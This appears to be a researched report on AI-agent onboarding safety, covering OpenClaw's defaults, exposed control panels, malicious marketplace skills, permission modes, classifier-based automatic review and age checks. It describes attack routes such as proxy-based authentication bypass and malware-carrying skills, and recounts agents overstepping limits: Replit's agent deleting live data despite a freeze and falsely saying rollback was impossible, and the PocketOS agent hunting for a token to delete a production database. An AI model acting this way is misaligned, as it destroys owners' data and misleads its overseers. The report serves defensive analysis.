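### OpenClaw's quick start

OpenClaw's current setup guide, *Onboarding (CLI)*, describes two options for new users, Quick start and Custom setup. Quick start displays one line pointing to the security guide and records that the operator has acknowledged it. It then detects any AI services the computer can already use, tests the one the operator picks, and opens the control panel in a browser. The agent starts with full access and, unless the operator declines, keeps running in the background after the window closes.

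Only Custom setup displays the full security note and requires the operator to confirm it. The people who choose this longer route probably need the warning least. Earlier versions showed the note to everyone. A guide on lzw.me reproduces the opening screen, which described OpenClaw as "a hobby project and still in beta". Showing everyone the full note may not have helped much, though. The data security company Cyera, which installed the agent for *The OpenClaw Security Saga* (2026), remarked, "who reads instructions these days?"

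Connecting accounts takes more work, but how hard an account is to connect has little to do with how dangerous the connection is. According to OpenClaw's *CLI Onboarding Reference*, an operator can connect WhatsApp by scanning a code, while Telegram requires a bot token and Google Chat a service account. Scanning the code links the operator's own WhatsApp account, so the easiest of the three connections can also expose the most information. The setup program stores the keys for AI services as plain text by default, so anyone who can read the files can use the keys.

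For a short time, new installations started with much less access. According to OpenClaw's release notes, version 2026.3.2, from March 2026, limited them to messaging tools unless the operator asked for more. A later change to OpenClaw's code restored the tools for files and commands, and Quick start now grants full access. CoClaw, an unofficial site, describes users who felt that the restricted agent had turned from a teammate into a chat window. That is weak evidence for why the developers restored the tools, but it suggests that a novice who installs an agent to get work done may mistake a restrictive default for a fault.

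Connecting a service can also give an agent more reach than the operator expects. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of security reports about OpenClaw, quotes a user who connected Discord and Telegram and then found the agent sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with the messaging tool can, by default, send messages across different conversations and chat services. Access failures, such as weak authentication and permissive defaults, were the largest category of weaknesses in the study, at 35.3%.

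### How a private control panel became public

OpenClaw's gateway is the program that links the model, chat apps and tools, and the operator manages it through a web page. On an ordinary computer, the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, through 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) reports that password protection was off by default until late January 2026. That default seemed reasonable as long as no stranger could connect.

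Some operators, however, wanted to open the panel from another device. One way to do this is a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them to another program on the same machine. Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched* explains what happened if the operator configured it badly:

1. A stranger visited the proxy's public address.
2. The proxy passed the request to the gateway through 127.0.0.1.
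3. The gateway treated the request as local and granted full access without a password.

An operator who tested this from a phone would see the panel load and conclude that the setup worked. The screen would not show that everyone else could load the panel too.

OpenClaw can also be installed in a container, which packages a program with what it needs and separates it from the rest of the machine. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports that the security rating company SecurityScorecard found the panel was reachable from every network "out of the box". *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a code review that largely defends OpenClaw, found that this was true of the container version but not of an ordinary installation. OpenClaw's own documentation is consistent with the review. A novice who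 follows a guide for containers therefore gets a different default from one who follows a guide for laptops, and may not know that the two differ.

### What an outsider could reach

Kaspersky describes how the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly got into exposed installations and obtained keys for Anthropic's models, Telegram tokens, Slack accounts and months of chat history. He could also send messages as the owner and run commands with full administrator privileges. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, describes a similar investigation in which the researcher read passwords from the agent's configuration file and then asked the agent, through its chat window, to use its tools. The administrator privileges there applied inside a container, which gave the rest of the machine some protection, but the stolen keys still worked anywhere.

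Owners had little time to notice a mistake. Fogel and Cohen set up a decoy gateway, and the first probes arrived within minutes. Within hours, attackers were sending commands written specifically for this software.

A panel that only the owner could reach was still vulnerable. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker put the address of their server in a link. If the owner clicked the link, OpenClaw connected to that server without asking and sent it the token that unlocks the panel. Techzine notes that this worked even on installations that accepted only local connections. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, released on 29 January, but most of the exposed installations were running older versions.

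### When a password became compulsory

On 26 January 2026, according to the code review, the developers tightened a check that stops the gateway from starting without a token or password if other machines can reach it. Later that month, version 2026.1.29 removed the option to run without authentication. SecureMolt's *OpenClaw*, an unofficial site, links the removal to incidents in which people put the agent on rented public servers without a password.

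OpenClaw later restored a no-password mode, but the operator has to select it. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, setup now generates a token automatically, even for local use, and the gateway won't start with a wider connection unless authentication is in place. The gateway also rejects requests that come through a proxy the operator hasn't listed as trusted. Containers still listen on all networks by default, but the authentication requirement applies to them too.

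The automatic token takes the novice almost no effort, because the software creates it and the operator need not understand why. The proxy rule does slow the novice, because an operator who sets up a proxy now gets an error and has to find out what to configure. Previously, the panel would have opened for the operator and for any stranger.

### Why the counts differ

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys, which scans the internet, searched for web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", after the project's two earlier names. The search would have missed any control panel that already used the OpenClaw name.

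SecurityScorecard looked for the panel's icons, security certificates and related domain names. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that this search found 40,214 installations on 28,663 internet addresses, so part of the gap comes from counting several installations at one address. SecurityScorecard's count was also still rising, and had passed 135,000 by 12 February, according to Constantinescu (2026) in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*.

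Two later figures from Censys data differ roughly eightfold. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) counted 63,070 installations on 31 March, including only those that Censys had confirmed since the previous day on four specific ports. Claw Times relays an interview in which a security executive searched Censys live and got almost 500,000 results. It doesn't give his search terms, so readers can't tell how many of those results were working copies of OpenClaw.

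| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Exposed installations |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 |
| Cyera | By 4 February | 24,478 servers, most of them not online |
| SecurityScorecard | 9 February | 40,214 |
| SecurityScorecard | 12 February | More than 135,000 |
| CyberDesserts, using Censys | 31 March | 63,070 |
| Security executive, using Censys | March | Almost 500,000 |

None of these is a count of unlocked panels. Most of the installations Censys saw in January still required a token. Kaspersky cites a separate scan from late January that found nearly 1,000 with no authentication. Censys's total rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in a few days, so the open share could have been about one in 20 or far higher, depending on when the scan took place.

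### Did the new default reduce exposure?

The number of exposed OpenClaw installations probably did not fall between February and the end of March, although CyberDesserts reports a 53% drop. That figure comes from comparing SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with Censys's count of 63,070, and the two scanners use different methods. Censys's own counts nearly tripled between January and March, although its search also changed. Nobody knows how many people were running OpenClaw, so the risk for each user could have risen or fallen.

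According to the code review, 78% of the installations that SecurityScorecard found still carried one of the project's two older names, and so probably lacked the January security changes. New defaults don't protect owners who never update, and Claw Times reports that OpenClaw has no central way to update or switch off installations, so each owner has to do it. Researchers could test the effect of the changes better by sorting the installations in a single scan by version and recording how many in each group accept a command without a password.

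MongoDB, a widely used database, went through a similar change. Early versions accepted connections from any network without a password unless the owner restricted them. In 2014, its official Linux packages began accepting only local connections by default, but other ways of installing it kept the open setting. In January 2017, extortionists erased tens of thousands of exposed databases and demanded payment for the data. Version 3.6, released later that year, made local-only connections the general default. The attacks also gave owners a strong reason to secure their databases, so any later improvement can't be attributed entirely to the new default. The three-year gap between the two changes is still relevant to OpenClaw, because its container version also kept a more open setting than the ordinary one.

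### What add-on skills request, and what some of them steal

After setup, operators extend OpenClaw with skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that teach the agent a new task. Anyone can publish them on a marketplace called ClawHub. Cyera analysed 1,937 skills by community developers:

| What the skill requested or did | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Google Workspace | 336 | 17% |
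| Access to Microsoft 365 | 170 | 9% |
| Downloaded unsigned, password-protected programs | 179 | 9% |
| Requested private keys or passwords | More than 127 | 7% |

Many of the requests were broad. Some skills requested Gmail's "modify" access, which includes sending mail, or full access to Google Drive, and a few requested the master password of a password manager. A skill's author, who may know nothing about the operator's needs, chooses how much access to request. The figures count skills, not installations, so they don't show how many people granted such access.

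Other skills were malicious. Researchers at the security company Koi checked 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%, of which 335 belonged to a single campaign. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that Koi later raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites another analysis that traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, 677 of them to one account. Publishing a skill required only one text file and an account more than a week old.

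Most of these skills relied on victims following setup instructions. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 of 703 malicious skills (86%) offered an ordinary-looking task but first required the user or the agent to install another program, which was the malware. Kaspersky describes one such program, "AuthTool", which stole browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets after victims followed an installation guide and ran it themselves.

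A novice has little chance of spotting this, since OpenClaw's own installation also begins with pasting a command that downloads and runs a program. A hard installation can make matters worse by getting people used to running commands they don't understand. A skill's popularity is also a poor guide to its safety. Cisco tested a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which someone had pushed to the top of the rankings, and found that it secretly sent data to an outside server (Underhill, 2026, *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*). Since the end of March, OpenClaw has blocked the installation of skills that its scanner flags as dangerous, unless the operator overrides the block.

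### Friction that protects, and friction that wears away

The two kinds of friction affect different terms in the formula for expected harm. A hard installation reduces the number of operators, while compulsory authentication reduces each operator's chance of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people want a self-hosted assistant and a hard installation stops 8,000 of them. If 5% of the remaining 2,000 leave their panel open, 100 people are exposed. With an easy installation and the same error rate, 500 are exposed, and possibly more, because the newcomers are likely to be less skilled. If compulsory authentication cuts the rate to 0.5%, only 50 people are exposed, even though all 10,000 have the assistant.

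Narrow connections also protect the operator, as the mailbox example showed, and so does a pairing code. On most chat apps, OpenClaw sends an unknown sender a code and does not act on the message until the owner approves the code.

A trial run without live data also protects a novice, but setup programs rarely include one. A guide from Base, a cryptocurrency network, has users start the agent on a test network with test money, so a mistaken payment costs nothing. Kaspersky recommends a spare computer and throwaway accounts. A trial is good at revealing wrong settings, because they cause trouble every time, but it can easily miss rare errors. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of jobs, a trial of 20 jobs has about an 82% chance of showing no serious mistakes (0.99<sup>20</sup>). Approval prompts and narrow permissions are therefore still necessary after the trial.

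OpenClaw is quickly becoming easier to install. Early in 2026, Kaspersky considered it mostly "a playground for tech geeks". NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* now reduces getting started to one command, a disclaimer and the recommended Quick start. A Codecademy tutorial for beginners describes the quick start's settings as "safe defaults". Once the AI connection works, the operator can ask OpenClaw to set up skills and web search. CyberDesserts mentions reports of mass installation events outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen.

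A general chatbot can help with the remaining steps. RAND's trial suggested that AI helps novices most with the first steps of an unfamiliar task, and someone stuck on an installation can paste in the error message and run whatever command comes back. But following a chatbot's advice this way can also undo a protective step. An operator whose phone can't reach the assistant might be told to open the gateway to every network, and a warning in the manual won't help if they never read it. A gateway that won't start without a password still protects them, even if they follow that advice.

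None of this protection hinders an operator who means harm, whose main obstacles in setup were the technical work and the cost. The cost can be considerable. Kaspersky mentions a journalist whose experiments with OpenClaw used 180 million tokens, the small units of text by which AI services charge. Even modest obstacles could matter, since LizardStresser's Bitcoin-only payments may have turned away many casual customers. As installation gets easier, stopping harmful operators depends more on the AI service's identity checks and refusals. However, quick start also detects models already running on the operator's own computer, where no provider can apply those checks or refusals.

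## Default permissions and approval prompts

A required password keeps strangers from accessing an agent but does not prevent the agent's own mistakes. In two well-documented accidents, an agent had access to a live database that it did not need for its task, and nothing stopped it from deleting the data.

### Replit, July 2025: a freeze that nothing enforced

Replit runs a platform where people build software by describing it to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an application there. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* and Fortune describe the accident:

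1. Lemkin declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything. Eleven of his warnings were in capital letters.
2. Some database queries came back empty, and the agent ran destructive commands without asking him.
3. The test and live versions of the application shared one database, so the commands deleted live records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.
4. The agent told Lemkin that he could not reverse the deletion. He later recovered the data manually.

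The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. According to SaaStr, Replit's platform had no way to enforce one.

The false report in step 4 could have made the loss permanent. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. The agent lacked access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, and Lemkin at first believed its report. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

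### PocketOS, April 2026: a token for domains that could delete a database

PocketOS makes the software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as he explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The company's database ran on Railway, a hosting service. An account on bubbles.town gives the sequence:

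1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes.
2. It ran into login details that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database.
3. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of live data.
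4. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service commands. The live database was gone in nine seconds.

According to the AI Incident Database, Railway did not ask for confirmation or check whether the request concerned staging or the live system. It also stored the volume's backups in the same volume, and the newest copy that seemed recoverable was three months old.

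Railway restored the data. Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, but that Railway keeps separate disaster-recovery copies at another site. Crane did not know this at first. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway's early messages suggested neither the database nor its backups were recoverable.

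### What the operators knew

Neither operator was a complete beginner. Crane runs a software company, and Lemkin had long worked around people who run such companies, although he was building this application without a developer. The two accidents are therefore not evidence that novices cause more damage than experts, and two cases are too few to establish a rate.

The accidents show that people with general software experience may still not know a crucial fact about the system they are using. Lemkin did not know that his test and live versions shared a database, and the PocketOS token had permissions unrelated to its purpose. A novice would be even less likely to notice either problem. A safeguard that works only if the operator knows about the danger would probably fail novices more often than it failed these two men.

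### Who decides before an action runs

Current coding agents offer roughly four permission modes.

| Mode | What runs without a question | Who decides about the rest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Mostly reading and searching | The operator | The operator may not read or understand the prompt |
| Sandbox | Work inside the project folder, without network access | The operator, when the agent needs to go outside | Valuable data may be inside the folder |
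| Automatic review | Routine work | A classifier | It may misjudge what the operator wanted |
| No checks | Nearly everything | Nobody | Almost every mistake takes effect |

A sandbox greatly reduces the number of actions that need an approval decision. In a typical sample of 10,000 Codex actions by OpenAI's own staff, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed a decision (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

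Inside the project folder, safety depends partly on version control, which stores earlier versions of files so that people can restore them. OpenAI says Codex recommends read-only access in a folder without version control. Where version control exists, Codex protects the version control records from changes by the agent. Claude Code lets the agent edit most project files without a check, on the grounds that the operator can review the changes through version control. A novice who has never set it up may have no earlier version to restore.

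In automatic review, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the operator. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. A fast filter first allows or blocks an action, erring towards blocking. If it blocks the action, the second stage reasons about it more carefully and makes the final decision. The classifier sees the operator's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. Unlike the classifiers providers use to detect criminal use, it judges whether the operator authorised an action, so it offers little protection against an operator who wants to do harm.

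In one of Anthropic's examples, which resembles the PocketOS accident, an agent ran into a login error and began searching settings and files for other tokens. Claude Code's classifier is supposed to block this, but Crane was running Anthropic's model in Cursor. Users who choose a provider's model do not automatically get all of the provider's safeguards.

### Where Claude Code and Codex start

Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file change and command, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's March 2026 announcement of automatic review. On 14 August, automatic review became the default on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. People who had already chosen another default keep that setting.

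OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks. In that mode, the agent asks before it does anything outside its sandbox. In the ChatGPT desktop app, automatic review and full access appear in the menu only after the operator enables them in the settings, and enabling a mode does not select it.

A novice who keeps the default settings relies mainly on a classifier when using Claude Code, and on a sandbox and their own judgement when using Codex. OpenClaw's quick start grants full access.

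### Prompts that almost everyone approves

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off, and 62% of users had either run a session with the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

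Other users had written rules that approved commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had at least one such rule. Many of the rules covered anything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice means almost any command. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI, who presumably know more about the risk than most people, so the habit is not confined to novices. OpenAI's researchers blame the constant interruptions and add that people approve commands they don't understand.

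A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If 99 in 100 requests are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, also approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

Users rejected plans more often than commands, turning down 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work. This may be partly because a plan in ordinary language is easier to judge than a command, but people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different design. To learn whether operators notice danger, researchers have to show them something already known to be dangerous.

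### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

Anthropic studied approval prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect.

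The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%). Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, which blocked 937 (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If either could have blocked a command, they would have stopped 943 commands together, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

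Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits the usual argument about approval fatigue, that people stop reading when they see too many prompts. Showing fewer prompts would help, but fatigue accounts for only a small part of the failure, because testers approved some 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Most testers either did not look closely from the start or did not recognise the danger.

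The exact figures are doubtful. Anthropic was studying its own product and used the results to justify a new default. The testers had no data of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than owners, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The gap is large enough that it would remain even if the bias were considerable. If owners had blocked commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still have blocked only about 41% of them.

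Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in this study. That rate matters because a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff in an earlier test. The company also does not break down the testers' results by skill, so readers can't tell whether novices did worse than experienced programmers.

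### Evidence from real sessions and staged attacks

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with automatic review. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions manually may do different work. The flagged sessions are also not a random sample, so neither percentage describes ordinary use.

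The safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks, so it is less likely that the company had merely fixed known examples.

In a third test, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several systems. None succeeded against the three Claude models with automatic review, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's equivalent. But only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded on average when they ran with no additional safeguards, so the test is weak evidence of what the classifier added. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

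### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of Claude Code's automatic review in April and found that it missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked (95% confidence interval: 73.8% to 87.4%). The researchers wrote 128 prompts about four routine jobs: cleaning up old branches of code, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting leftover files. The agent made 253 changes in response. In raw counts, the review missed 115 unauthorised actions and blocked 27, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

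At that time, Anthropic was reporting a 17% miss rate for the same system. That figure came from 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The system missed about nine of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. But sampling error cannot explain the gap between 17% and 81%.

Ji and colleagues attribute it to their tasks, which they deliberately designed to make clear what the user wanted but not which targets the agent could touch. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files, and the agent deletes a colleague's files along with the user's. The command looks ordinary and nothing in the request forbids it, so the test mostly measures whether the classifier can work out the limits of an incomplete instruction. Anthropic's later experiment used commands that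 were clearly dangerous in themselves, so it mostly measures whether the classifier recognises danger.

Coverage accounts for a smaller part of the difference. More than a third of the changes were of a kind that bypassed the classifier, but its miss rate was still 70.3% among the 160 changes it evaluated.

Nobody gave the ambiguous tasks to human reviewers, so there is no human result to compare with the 81%. An operator who read the prompt would have the advantage of knowing whose files they meant, but a novice may not know that the folder contains other people's files.

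### Stating the limits

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated these tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Under the original requests, the automatic reviewers missed 54% of the unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. In 132 of 143 cases, the rule that made the action unauthorised appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

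The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits, for example that the agent could delete only files in the test area that belonged to a named person and project. They showed the reviewers the same actions again, with and without that sentence.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions tested | 24 | 84 | 35 |
| Missed, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
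| Missed, limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Authorised actions blocked, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| Authorised actions blocked, limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which suggests that the reviewers had lacked information. A stronger model did not reliably help. The individual percentages are rough, especially for Claude Code, where the same 24 actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses in three rounds under the original requests.

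The agents also behaved better when they had the limits from the start, and none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 complete runs. Lemkin's agent ignored a limit he had repeated eleven times, but it was more than a year older and was working on a long, disorderly project rather than a short test task.

An operator can state some limits without technical knowledge. For example, "Only delete files that I created" is much safer than "clean this up". But Yang and colleagues took their limits from the answer key, so every one was complete and correct. A novice would leave some out, and the researchers did not test partial statements.

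A limit that a user states in the conversation can also be lost. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's classifier treats "don't push" as a reason to block an action, but it checks the conversation for that instruction each time. In a long session, the software may condense the conversation and drop the instruction. A deny rule in the settings lasts because the software enforces it in every mode, but a novice has to know that such rules exist.

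Automatic review also returns some decisions to the operator. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to showing approval prompts. This keeps the agent from trying indefinitely, but the novice then has to judge the actions that the classifier flagged as most doubtful. Anthropic advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves, but this only helps if they can tell whether a change is safe.

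### Limits that need no judgement

Other safeguards don't require anyone to recognise a bad action in time. Some make the action impossible, while others make it reversible or limit the damage it does. Reversibility reduces the damage per error in the formula for expected harm.

Of 1,000 dangerous commands like those in Anthropic's experiment, 864 would run at the testers' rate and 110 at the classifier's. If backups and delays let people undo nine in ten, an invented figure, the testers' errors would cause 86 lasting losses, fewer than the classifier's 110 without any means of recovery. Combining the classifier with backups and delays would reduce the losses to 11.

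Replit and Railway both made changes of this kind after their accidents.

| | At the time of the accident | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's databases | Test and live versions shared one | Separate databases, with the agent limited to the test one by default |
| Replit's recovery | Rollback existed, but the agent denied it | Easier restoration, and access to the documentation for the agent |
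| Replit's planning | No way to discuss changes without risking them | A planning-only mode |
| Deletion through Railway's API | Immediate | Delayed by 48 hours |
| Deletion of Railway's backups | Happened with the volume | Also delayed |

Railway also promised to make the choice of token clearer. These changes directly address the causes of the two accidents, but neither company's account includes accident rates from before and after the changes, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

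### Narrow tokens

Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access to Railway. An account token works everywhere the customer has access, a workspace token works in one team's area, and a project token works in one project or even one environment, such as staging. The fourth kind is a login for outside applications, for which the user grants individual permissions. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind. Railway acknowledges that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access.

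A token limited to staging would have prevented the accident, because Railway would have refused a request to delete the live volume. But PocketOS wanted its token for managing web domains, probably on the live system. Railway describes the first three kinds of token as limiting where they work, not what they can do there, so a project token for the live environment might have allowed the same deletion. The safest token for this job would permit only domain changes.

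Keeping powerful tokens where an agent can't find them also helps. Railway now lets an operator connect an agent by logging in through a browser and choosing which projects the agent can reach. The tokens are short-lived, and none stay on the operator's disk. This protects a novice who limits the agent to one project, but not one who selects every project to avoid further questions.

### Delayed deletion and separate backups

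Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours when the PocketOS accident happened. Only the API deleted immediately, and agents tend to use the API. This gave people using the dashboard more protection than programs using the API, which made sense when those programs were scripts that engineers had written and checked.

A delay helps only if somebody notices in time. The owner of a car rental system finds out within minutes that the database is gone. A small club whose membership records disappear on a Friday evening may not look until Monday, after the 48 hours have passed.

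A deletion delay also has to cover data deleted inside a volume. Railway's delay applies to whole volumes, but an agent can empty or overwrite a database and leave the volume in place. In a support thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the same recovery that PocketOS had received. Railway replied that the two situations were very different because its emergency copies protect against the loss of a volume.

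denseflux, in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, describes a similar loss on Railway's hobby plan. An agent was supposed to install a new program beside a live application and give it a database of its own. It connected the program to the live database instead, which overwrote the data. The hobby plan did not include backups, and Railway's automated reply said that the company does not restore data after actions by users. The customer expected to spend many hours, perhaps days, entering the data again. People on such plans are probably less experienced on average than paying businesses, so a backup that costs extra may be missing where it would help most.

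Backups protect against overwriting as well as deletion, provided that the agent cannot delete them too. A copy may disappear with the original if it is in the same volume or if the same token can erase both. How long the service keeps copies also matters. Railway's *Backups* describes daily copies kept for six days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. A customer with only daily copies who discovers an error after a week has nothing left from before it happened. Using all three schedules covers mistakes noticed the next morning as well as those noticed two months later.

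Replit lets customers restore a live database to an earlier point in time. Replit's *Data recovery* gives Core plan customers seven days of history. Test databases have a separate rollback feature on all plans.

### Test data apart from live data

Replit introduced a trial version of separate test and live databases in July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit's *Development and production* explains that a published application now gets its own live database. On current systems, Replit creates it automatically if the test database contains data. Customers with an older type of database must turn this option on when they publish, so the earliest customers may still lack the protection.

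If Replit had separated test and live databases when Lemkin was building his application, the agent's commands would have affected test records. Even with this separation, a badly designed change can reach live data when the operator publishes a new version, because Replit then copies changes in the database's structure to the live system. A novice may publish such a change without realising.

PocketOS kept staging separate from its live system, and the agent was working in staging. The separation failed because the agent could access a token for the live system. A separate staging database protects the live one only if the agent has no access to the live database's credentials.

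### Spending caps, and actions nobody can take back

An agent with a payment card can make expensive mistakes quickly. A spending cap limits the loss if the bank or the seller enforces it. With $50 on a prepaid card, the agent can lose at most $50, whether it buys the wrong thing or repeats the right purchase ten times. An email alert at $50 does not limit the loss, because the agent may have spent far more by the time anyone reads it.

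The period a spending cap covers also matters. An agent with a limit of $600 a month can spend all of it in the first hour, while a limit of $20 a day gives the owner a chance to notice a problem after the first $20. A cap does not prevent a bad purchase below the limit, and it may not cover a subscription or contract that leads to later charges.

Some actions still cannot be undone, such as leaking a confidential file or sending a customer an insulting email. Anthropic's classifier is supposed to block the agent from sending code or secrets outside, even if the operator asks. To send them anyway, the operator has to leave automatic review or run the command personally. For email, a simpler limit is to let the agent write drafts but not send them. The operator then reviews a message instead of a command, and most people can judge a message without knowing anything about computers.

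## Age and identity checks

Providers use age and identity checks to try to establish who an operator is, so they can refuse some people or offer them a restricted version of an agent. Permissions and approval prompts, by contrast, work the same way for everyone. Companies introduced most of these identity and age checks to protect children from unsuitable content or to keep attackers away from hacking features. The checks do little to protect an honest adult who gives an agent too much access.

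### What each check establishes

| Check | What the person does | What it establishes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated age | Enters a date of birth | Only what the person chose to enter | They enter an earlier year |
| Estimated age | Nothing, because the provider analyses how they use the account | That the account probably belongs to a minor or an adult | They use an adult's account |
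| Document or selfie check | Photographs an ID, their face or both | That they match the ID or look old enough | An adult completes it for them |
| Vetting | Describes their work and may have to supply evidence | That they plausibly need a restricted capability | They misuse a genuine security job |

None of these checks measures intent, and only the stricter forms of vetting consider skill. Age is a poor guide to either. The 15-year-old arrested over the attack on Bandai Channel could program well, and a 50-year-old who has never used a command line would pass every age check. The alleged leader of the Seoul group was 32 and had spent three years carrying out simulated attacks for a security company, so even vetting might have approved him.

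### Teen accounts and agent features

OpenAI began estimating users' ages in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model bases its estimate on how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, how they use it over time and the age they gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics they discuss. If the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the protections for under-18s. An adult can remove them by sending Persona, an identity verification company, a selfie or a government ID, depending on the country.

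Since August, these accounts have received a separate version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists protections against content about self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sex. The teen version also steers students away from copying homework answers, and parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. The announcement does not cover what an agent may run, delete or buy, and content filters would not stop a 15-year-old from accidentally deleting the family's photos.

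OpenAI's help page on age prediction mentions "some feature limits" for teenagers, and OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says adults can use features that teenagers cannot. Neither page names the features, so a parent cannot tell from them whether a 15-year-old can use an agent.

The January announcement covers consumer plans and does not mention business accounts or OpenAI's API, so it is unclear whether age prediction applies to those. A self-hosted assistant such as OpenClaw typically connects to a model through an API, and a teenager with an API key may never encounter age prediction.

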